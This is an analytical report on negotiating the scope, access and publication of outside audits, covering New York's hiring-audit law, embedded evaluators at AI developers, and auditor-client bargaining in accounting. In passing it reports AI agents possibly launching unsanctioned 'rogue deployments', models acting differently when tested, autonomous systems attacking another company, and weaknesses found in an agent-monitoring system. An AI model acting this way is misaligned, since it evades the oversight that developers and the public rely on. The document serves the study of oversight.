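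The choice of metric narrows the audit further. For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, half the women and half the men might score above the median, while nearly all the top scores go to men. The ratio of the two shares would be a perfect 1.0, but an employer that interviewed only the top tenth would see almost no women. The city's guidance also allows a vendor to give the auditor data from many employers at once. Bommasani and colleagues note that the guidance does not address the difference between pooled ratios and ratios for each position.

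Some auditors have gone further than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds governance and risk assessment to the required statistics, on the grounds that mathematics alone cannot capture the effects of bias. An employer that wants only to comply has little reason to pay for the extra work.

Most employers seem to have published nothing. Soon after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black found results from five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). Groves and colleagues counted only nineteen audits published in the first six months (cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, 2024). Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants.

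These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without an audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may not use such a tool, and an outsider usually cannot tell which.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about how the law worked. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. They also found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The negotiation therefore continued without auditors, during the city's rule-making and inside each employer's legal department.

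Enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city agency responsible for the law and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the agency had found one. The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has since agreed to most of the recommendations.

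Taking the choice of questions away from the deployer therefore does not widen an audit by itself. The city usefully protected a few questions from negotiation, but it gave auditors no reason to ask any others and let employers decide whether even those few would be asked. A legislature that wants broad audits has to write a broad scope into the law and check deployers' claims that the law does not cover them.

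### How AI developers scope outside tests

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI models still negotiate the scope of an audit with the auditors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work, which differ in how much control the outsiders have over the questions.

Evaluators have the most freedom in independent evaluations, where outside teams apply their own methods to a particular capability. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking, among other risks. OpenAI still helps to choose what the evaluators test.

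Outsiders have a smaller role in a methodology review. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could become if someone retrained it for harm. OpenAI asked outside reviewers to comment on these experiments instead of running their own, because few others had the equipment to do so. The main question was whether the model could reach the "High" level of capability that OpenAI itself had defined. OpenAI changed the experiments in response to some of the reviewers' suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

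In the third kind, specialists try out a model on problems from their own field. For instance, biologists made up their own scenarios and rated how much the model would help a novice, but OpenAI had already chosen what it wanted to learn.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that checking selected parts of a developer's own work may be enough for models far from the capability levels that developers consider dangerous. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the developer's own tests usually determine how far a model is from those levels. If the tests are poor, the developer may ask for a light review of a model that needs a thorough one.

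Confirmation can also mean reviewing a company's own risk report, as METR has done for Anthropic. The reviewer takes a claim, such as that a model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development", and traces the argument back to the evidence. This can expose weak tests, hidden assumptions and overconfident conclusions. But the reviewer is checking the report's claims, and the company decides which claims to make. If the report does not mention teenagers becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, for example, the reviewer has no claim about that risk to check. A company may therefore find it easier to pass the review if it makes fewer or weaker claims.

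Hiring audits had the same structure. Wilson and colleagues thought their audit of pymetrics had succeeded partly because the company had already documented practices they could test. In BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), also of pymetrics, the lead auditor's job was to give an opinion on "the Company's assertions" about its bias testing. Auditors like documented claims because they can say clearly whether a claim is true. Whether the company has made the right claims is a separate question. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post about a New York law on AI developers, calls work on this question "framework adequacy assessment". An assessor would judge whether a company's safety framework can manage the risks it covers, as well as whether the company follows it. The post concedes that there is no authoritative standard for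 judging adequacy yet.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that when an organization sets the scope of its risk management, which is the first stage, it also decides which impacts to emphasize, which stakeholders to involve and how to measure success. The paper adds that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. An outside reviewer who starts from the organization's list will probably miss what it omits.

 

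The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, develops shared methods for evaluating AI. In July 2026, its *Best Practice* advised outside evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a test, then to define exactly what they are measuring, state the scope, and "acknowledge any excluded aspects". The network also warns that automated grading can push evaluators toward whatever a machine can easily score. An evaluator can therefore narrow the scope by choosing a convenient method, even without pressure from the deployer.

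### Telling useful focus from harmful narrowing

In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people" and protect companies more than the public. The center gave the New York law as an example of a scope too narrow to change what employers do.

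The usual defence of a narrow scope is that it allows deeper work. The pymetrics audit supports this, because the team could read the code, attack it and rerun the bias tests with different ways of filling in missing data. ORCAA, which audited HireVue, heard about a wider range of problems but relied on the company's assurances about the fixes. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) partly agreed with the case for a narrow scope, writing that even a highly specific inquiry with little independence can produce useful insights, and recommended fitting the scope to a defined set of goals.

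Both sides can be right, since a narrow audit does little harm if readers know how narrow it is and someone else examines the rest. To tell useful focus from harmful narrowing, it helps to check whether the published report states and explains its exclusions, and whether someone else with enough access covers them.

| | Stated? | Explained? | Covered by someone else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pymetrics, 2020 | Yes, in detail | Mostly, by legal standards and the auditors' expertise | Only pymetrics checked real applicants' results until Bommasani and colleagues did |
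| HireVue, 2020 | Yes, by ORCAA, but HireVue called the case "representative" | Partly | ORCAA's report names nobody for the custom assessments |
| Local Law 144 | The required measures are public, but employers' decisions that they are exempt often are not | Rarely by employers | Sometimes, when an auditor adds to the legal minimum |

The third question is the hardest to answer with a yes. The Northeastern team was unusually open about what its audit excluded, yet six years passed before independent results for each position were published. A deployer's promise to check the rest itself should not count as a yes, because the audit exists partly to test such promises.

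The test also misses exclusions that nobody has thought of, because they can't be stated. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent bias audits concentrate on settings such as hiring and child protection, and that researchers think the discovery of new harms gets too little attention. An evaluator can reduce the problem by publishing its own early list of questions beside the agreed scope, and by reserving some time for problems that neither covers. The issue with short answers in HireVue's system came to light after ORCAA asked people how the system could fail, without first telling them which failures counted.

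## What evaluators may see, and what they may publish in return

Even when the agreed scope includes the right question, an evaluator often needs evidence from the deployer to answer it. ORCAA, for example, could not find out who had given up before starting a HireVue assessment, because the company's data did not show it. An evaluator with deeper access detects more, but also learns more that the deployer wants to keep private. The deployer therefore asks for something in return, such as a promise of confidentiality, a chance to review the report before release, or the right to redact it.

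In the formula for expected findings, deeper access raises d, the chance of detecting a flaw, while the deployer's conditions can lower r, the chance that the finding stays in the report. If access doubles d from 0.3 to 0.6, readers still learn of more flaws as long as more than half of the findings stay in. Redaction complicates this calculation because the deployer can remove part of a finding, such as the evidence for a conclusion that is left in place.

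Companies have real reasons to ask for such rights. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of how it trains its models. An evaluator that leaked either kind would probably not get access again.

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, therefore organises much of its work around confidentiality. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the model writes. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews.

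Most of these precautions don't harm the public, but the limits on what METR's staff can say might. Staff may comment on AI developers only on the basis of public information, and outside official communications they should avoid blanket remarks, such as that no company is close to a certain ability. The people who know most about unreleased models can therefore say very little about them informally, so the public depends on what METR's official reports may include.

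### From the public interface to a desk inside the company

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator tests a model that anyone can use. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations and marks each as either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Those marked "No company involvement" tested Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Such an evaluator has no obligations to the developer and can publish whatever it finds, but it sees only the released model and learns nothing about how the company monitors the model or uses it internally.

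With more access, evaluators can test a model before its release. OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4. Evaluators can then warn of a problem before it reaches the public, but they usually have to keep some of what they see confidential. When a reader asked about the redactions in METR's published evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR replied that the removed material consisted of details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato added that none of this affected the conclusions.

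At the next level, the evaluator also receives internal information. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it had ten business days to test the model and could read the model's reasoning. But it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. In return, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. METR then approved the final text and told its readers about the arrangement. A right to edit is potentially stronger than a right to redact, because readers can't see which sentences were edited, while an evaluator can point out the gap a redaction leaves.

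Technology might make this trade easier. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a secure audit "enclave" from AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute. Carly Tryens, on AVERI's site, presents it as a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing. A company might show an auditor more if it worried less about leaks. The two sides would still have to agree on what the auditor could publish.

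The highest level of access goes to the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access close to that of an employee. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or undermine the people in charge of them, argued for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026). The paper argues that testing the finished model comes too late for some of the worst risks, because companies use models internally long before they release them. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model is running. And a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. By Apollo's account, the problem arose during development, long before the final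 version that outsiders usually test.

Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do this kind of work, but another case supports the same conclusion. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, though METR has not verified this. An evaluator with access only to the public interface could not have run that exercise, however skilled.

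### A joint report on four companies

METR tried a different bargain in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It looked at how AI agents worked inside each company from February 16 to March 16, instead of testing one model shortly before release. It wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of them runs autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission.

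Each of the four companies first gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and a wide range of private information about how it used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. Finally, METR published a report on all four in May. That report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

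No company could veto the public report. METR gave a week's notice of publication by sending out a draft, and made minor edits in response to comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish, so this made it considerably more independent.

The companies could still redact or anonymize private information about themselves, however, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Until a company had approved some of its private information for the report, it could also withdraw for any reason, and METR would not tell the public.

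Silent exit can distort the results even if every sentence in the final report is true. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise and four have serious weaknesses. After each company reads its private report, two of those four leave. The public report then covers eight companies, two with serious weaknesses, so the rate appears to be 25% instead of the original 40%. METR named its four participants, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth company began the exercise and left.

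The option could also affect companies that stay, because an evaluator who knows that a harsh private report might drive a company away has a reason to soften it. But without the option, some of the four might never have joined.

METR writes that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim.

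METR nevertheless stands by its conclusions. It says the claims it left out were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. The unmentioned redactions removed interesting supporting details, but nothing that METR thought important to its conclusions. It regards the pilot as a good step toward a method that others can repeat, and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

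This is a reasonable defence, as evaluators should drop claims they cannot support. But an evaluator can be stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, and METR does not mention whether it also dropped equally weak flattering claims. The decision not to invite comparisons also had a drawback, because a regulator with limited staff would have liked to know which of the four companies to visit first.

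### Embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment. It also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On October 15, it announced that a team from METR now had "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace.

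*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the METR team's access to internal tools and systems as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. It also reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. According to EconoTimes, though, Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. METR can therefore publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic has some control over how much evidence the published version includes.

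OpenAI followed on November 16. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised in September to give independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, whose tasks and terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
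| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | METR sets its own priorities within the run and access agreed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside the models as they compute | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

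Goodfire's arrangement looks least like an audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomes the help. He also relays a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, its staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also review some of OpenAI's tests and many records from past training and evaluation. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI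 refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will describe these conditions using AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' working terms.

Transluce controls its own report, but it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which takes away much of what the public might gain from embedding. Apollo had argued that outsiders need to be inside a company largely because some of the worst risks arise in models the company has not yet released. Transluce can look for problems in such models, which may raise d considerably, but r for those problems is zero as far as the public is concerned. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive an unredacted copy of the report and can press the company to act.

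Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish anything it learned in a discussion with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable.

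The rule about independent confirmation is close to what a careful evaluator would do anyway. The evaluator in the hospital example checked the nurses' remark against the records before relying on it. The rule does little harm if the evaluator can see such records. It matters much more if an employee describes something that nobody wrote down, such as a manager's decision to ignore a warning. In that case, Apollo could not publish what the employee said without OpenAI's confirmation, though it could report that OpenAI had refused to confirm it.

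Critics objected that none of this amounted to what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. She values conversations with staff because they "help you find your blind spots". Even Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. No assessor can read Slack, where employees message one another.

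OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. An OpenAI manager said the access covers some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The critics are right about the wording of the promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to that of an employee. But the pilots could produce useful results, and Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors while insisting that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The approved list seems the most worrying of the restrictions, because an employee who has noticed something wrong may be unwilling to raise it if the company will hear about the conversation first.

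### How fast Anthropic's research was speeding up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, is the most revealing test so far of what a company will let an evaluator see and then publish. It examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work on AI. The speed of this work matters well beyond the company because some researchers fear a point at which AI systems improve themselves with little human help, perhaps faster than anyone can make them safe.

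The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. By Bot Mutiny's account, they held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data. As Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR had deep access but could not look freely through Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

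METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

The estimate is based largely on an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic adapted it from an index by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025, the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

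Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Many of the benchmarks are also nearly saturated, meaning models already get most answers right and have little room to improve.

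METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it called this substantially uncertain as well. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers at the company had seen "signs of life" and thought such contributions might come soon.

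According to the report, Anthropic dropped a planned check partway through on how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic did not suppress a result, but the public lost the answer to an important question that the two sides had agreed to ask. METR also disclosed that a member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

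Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's consent, and did so extensively. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". METR could describe in general terms what was missing. A table in the report lists important evidence that METR saw but could not discuss, including intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

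Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help other AI companies move faster. This is believable, because a rival could learn a lot from knowing which obstacles Anthropic had hit and which methods had worked. Anyone worried about a race between AI companies might even want such details kept secret. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

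It is also hard to say which conclusion Anthropic would have preferred. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its chief executive called for slower AI development during METR's stay. The finding might please investors but embarrass the chief executive.

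### What a reader can infer when the evidence is missing

A reader who cannot see the evidence for a conclusion has to judge the evaluator instead. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Anthropic's pace has doubled and that it has not, and believes METR would report a doubling in 80% of cases where one had happened and in 20% of cases where none had. If METR reports a doubling, the reader should put the probability that one happened at 80%. If the reader suspects that METR is careless or under pressure, and would report a doubling in half the cases where none had happened, the probability is only about 62% (0.8 ÷ 1.3).

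Without published evidence, readers can judge these figures only by their opinion of METR. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

Redaction can also make the remaining evidence misleading. Suppose an evaluator has ten results, six suggesting a large acceleration and four suggesting a small one. The company redacts five of the six because they reveal the methods that worked best, with no intent to mislead. Readers now see one result that suggests a large acceleration and four that suggest a small one, and they may well conclude that the evaluator has exaggerated.

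If readers learn from a redaction notice that the most informative evidence is missing, they know not to recalculate the conclusion from what is left. The conclusion may then deserve more trust than the visible evidence alone would support, provided that the evaluator saw everything and the company could not change the conclusion. Readers still cannot tell from the notice which way the missing evidence points or whether the evaluator interpreted it well.

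The right to give a notice is useful even when an evaluator has nothing to report. Readers can learn something from the absence of a warning that a redaction mattered, but only if METR is always free to give one and no contract can forbid it. Readers also need to know what would have triggered a warning. In the report on four companies, METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant, whereas Sato's list for GPT-5 included items that METR considered unimportant. A list of every redaction leaves less to the evaluator's discretion and lets other experts argue about whether an item mattered.

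An evaluator who has seen the private material can sometimes correct what the company tells the public. In August, Anthropic announced that AI had sped up its research considerably, though not yet twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

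Readers would depend less on one evaluator's judgment if someone else examined the same unredacted evidence. Transluce's arrangement partly does this, because the board committee will see the full findings, but the committee belongs to the foundation behind the company under examination. A second outside evaluator with the same access would be a better check. Companies could also agree to release the redacted evidence after a year or two, when competitors would have little use for it.

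Until then, readers can consider what an evaluator might lose by giving a notice. METR observes that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. It therefore had little to gain by announcing that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, which makes the announcement easier to believe. A reassuring notice deserves less confidence when the evaluator hopes to be invited back.

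## How draft findings are negotiated

A contract may let a company redact or even veto an audit report, but a company can also change a report simply by commenting on the draft. Auditors still ask for comments because a damaging error is hard to correct once newspapers have repeated it, and because the company's objections show them which parts of their argument need more evidence.

A deployer's comments on a draft may be factual corrections, disputes over interpretation, or requests to soften or omit something. Suppose an auditor asks a bank's chatbot 500 questions, finds 30 wrong answers, and writes that the chatbot "often" misinforms customers about fees. The bank might send a new price list, which the auditor had not seen, showing that six of those answers were right. A document can settle a factual correction like this. The bank might instead dispute the interpretation, accepting that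 24 of the 500 answers (about 5%) were wrong but arguing that this should not count as "often" because its call-center staff make just as many mistakes. Or it might ask the auditor to write "occasionally" because a regulator will read the report. This request to soften gives the auditor no reason to think the draft is wrong.

The argument about call-center staff and the worry about the regulator could lead to the same edit. An auditor can tell them apart only by the reason the bank gives, and a bank that wants softer wording can usually find a respectable reason.

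*How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019) argues that evaluators should be as open to criticism as anyone else, and that those who see every requested change as an attack on their independence go too far. In *Don't you forget about me*, Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2023) accept influence from clients unless it distorts the evaluation. They say a client can correct errors and help the evaluator understand the subject without reducing the evaluator's independence, but should not push for a particular interpretation. Their model judges an attempt at influence by whether the client knows what it is doing, whether the consequences would make the evaluation worse, and whether they would violate scientific standards. The more of these conditions are met, the more destructive the influence. The condition about standards has the most weight in the model and is also the easiest for an auditor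 to assess, because it does not require guessing what the client was thinking.

### Bargaining over company accounts

Researchers have studied such exchanges most closely in financial auditing. An auditor who finds an error in a company's accounts proposes a correction, called an adjustment. The managers can accept it or try to persuade the auditor to waive it and leave the error in the accounts. Both sides want to agree, because the company needs a clean audit opinion to keep its shares listed and the auditor usually wants to keep the client.

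In *Evidence About Auditor–Client Management Negotiation Concerning Client's Financial Reporting*, Gibbins, Salterio and Webb (2001) asked 93 experienced audit partners, the senior auditors who sign the opinions, to describe a real negotiation of their choice. All the partners had negotiated with some of their clients, and 67% had done so with at least half of them. Because the partners picked the cases themselves, the negotiations they described were probably more memorable than most. Still, negotiation was common enough that it is hard to see it as a sign that an audit has gone wrong.

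Researchers have divided a negotiation into an accounting issue, a process and an outcome, which affects the next negotiation between the same people. MacTavish (2013) explains in *The Effect of Auditors' Communication of the Professional Practice Department Involvement* that audit partners mostly expected one side to win and the other to lose, and rarely looked for a new solution that would suit both. The issues were complex and time-consuming, and partners often consulted their firm's technical department.

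A follow-up study asked chief financial officers (CFOs) about such negotiations. They largely agreed with the audit partners that the accounting standards and the expertise of the people involved mattered most. Both groups considered the audit committee, the board members who are supposed to oversee the audit, almost entirely peripheral. The CFOs also thought they knew more than the auditors about both accounting and the business. An AI company's engineers may well think they know more than an outside evaluator, and with more justification, since they built the system.

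Auditors can use trivial errors as a bargaining tactic by showing them to the client and then giving them up, instead of dropping them without mention. Hatfield, Agoglia and Sanchez (2007), in *Client Characteristics and the Negotiation Tactics of Auditors*, ran computer-simulated negotiations in which auditors used this tactic more when the client was a tough negotiator and was inviting bids for next year's audit. In a second experiment, auditors who had the tactic available held out for larger corrections on the item that mattered. An auditor who deletes six findings from a draft may therefore have given up very little, or may have traded them to keep a more important finding. But such a bargain can make an AI audit report less informative, because a fault that looks trivial to the auditor and deployer may matter a great deal to the people it affects.

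Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, studied how auditors respond when they think a client is trying to mislead. They asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms about attempts to manage earnings, which means choosing accounting treatments to make profits look the way managers want. The auditors described 515 attempts. Yim (2013) breaks down the outcomes of these attempts in *Mixture and Continuous 'Discontinuity' Hypotheses*.

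| What the auditor did | Share of the 515 attempts |
|---|---|
| Required an adjustment | 44% |
| Let it stand because the client showed that it complied with the rules | 21% |
| Let it stand because the auditor lacked convincing evidence that the client was wrong | 17% |
| Let it stand for other reasons, usually because the amount was too small to matter | 18% |

The 17% may be the most worrying figure for anyone designing AI audits. In those cases, the auditor suspected manipulation but had the burden of proof and could not meet it, so the client's version went into the accounts. An AI evaluator often has less evidence than the company does, so putting the burden of proof on the evaluator would favor the company even more. The figures come from auditors' memories and cover only the attempts they noticed, so auditors probably stopped less than 44% of all attempts.

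Other researchers have counted the proposed corrections that auditors later waived. Braun (2001), in *The Disposition of Audit-Detected Misstatements*, cites a 1997 study by Wright and Wright in which auditors waived about half of material errors, those large enough to matter to someone using the accounts. *The Impact of Changes in the Reporting Environment* drew on the working papers of 163 audits that a large firm carried out in 2002, soon after several American accounting scandals. The firm's auditors waived 24.2% of the 458 adjustments they had proposed, a much smaller share than in earlier studies. Auditors may have become firmer because investors and a new regulator were watching them, but the studies covered different audits and did not count exactly the same thing.

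Auditors still waive serious errors, however. For *Audit Partners' Role in Material Misstatement Resolution*, Maksymov, Peecher and colleagues surveyed 462 audit partners and interviewed 24 partners, CFOs and audit committee members. The partners found material misstatements in about 9% of their audits of public companies and 15% of their audits of private companies. They waived some of these for reasons other than size, and often relied on their rapport with managers to resolve the misstatements.

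*The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments* (2022), which used a large sample of audits inspected by the US audit regulator, suggests that many waived corrections were not harmless. Companies whose auditors waived adjustments were more likely to have material misstatements in their accounts, and waivers were associated with pressure to meet earnings targets. The next year, the auditors worked harder, charged more and proposed more corrections. These are correlations, and companies with messy accounts might have both more waivers and more misstatements. But if clients had been right about most of the waived items, the auditors would have had little reason to do the extra work.

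### Vague rules and small amounts

A client has more room to argue when the rule is vague. *Auditor-Client Negotiations over Accounting Issues* (2013) examined 79 real negotiations at one of the four largest accounting firms. Of the factors studied, the precision of the accounting rule was the best predictor of the outcome and by far the best predictor of how firmly the auditor negotiated. Auditors were less firm when the client knew a lot about accounting or got on well with them.

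Managers can get around a precise rule by designing a transaction to satisfy its letter. Nelson and colleagues found that auditors were less likely to make a correction when managers had done this, and also when managers had relied on an imprecise rule without designing the transaction around it. So a precise rule helps an auditor mainly against clients who have not planned around it.

Clients can also ask auditors to waive errors below the materiality threshold the auditors have set. Messier and Schmidt (2018) point out that the standards are ambiguous about some errors that are large for one account but small for the company as a whole. Auditors can consider the nature of an error as well as its size, but they tend to give more thought to reasons for treating it as less serious than to reasons for treating it as more serious.

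Suppose the threshold is $5 million and an auditor finds four errors, each overstating profit by $2 million. If the two sides discuss them one at a time, the client can truthfully say that each is below the threshold, and profit ends up overstated by $8 million. In the follow-up study, CFOs tended to treat each issue separately, while the partners kept a list of several issues.

AI auditors have few agreed thresholds of either kind. The four-fifths rule in hiring is an exception, but its result can depend on whether the auditor pools data from different jobs, as it did for pymetrics. Most other risks have no such threshold. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 0.1% of a million conversations a day, the company can call the problem rare and the auditor can say that it happens a thousand times a day. Both descriptions are accurate, and no standard determines which one belongs in the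 summary.

The company will probably win many of these arguments, because it knows the system better and the auditor has no rule to point to. An auditor can improve its position by getting the company to agree in writing, before the tests, on what result would count as a serious problem. The company might then press for a lenient threshold, but neither side would know yet which threshold would produce a pass.

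### Pressure on program evaluators

Program evaluators rarely have anything as firm as an accounting standard, so their experience may be closer to that of AI auditors. Morris and Clark (2013), in *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, surveyed a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association, of whom 37% replied. Of the respondents, 42% said an important stakeholder had pressured them to misrepresent findings, and 70% of this group said it had happened more than once. Usually the stakeholder wanted the results to look more positive, or less negative, than the evaluator thought was justified. Evaluators who had been pressured may have been more likely to reply, so 42% could be too high for the profession as a whole.

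The evaluators judged that the pressure led to misrepresentation in 16% of the episodes. Morris and Clark infer that evaluators handle most incidents reasonably well. That seems fair, although people may be reluctant to admit, even anonymously, that they gave in. The evaluators were least satisfied when somebody changed a report without their consent.

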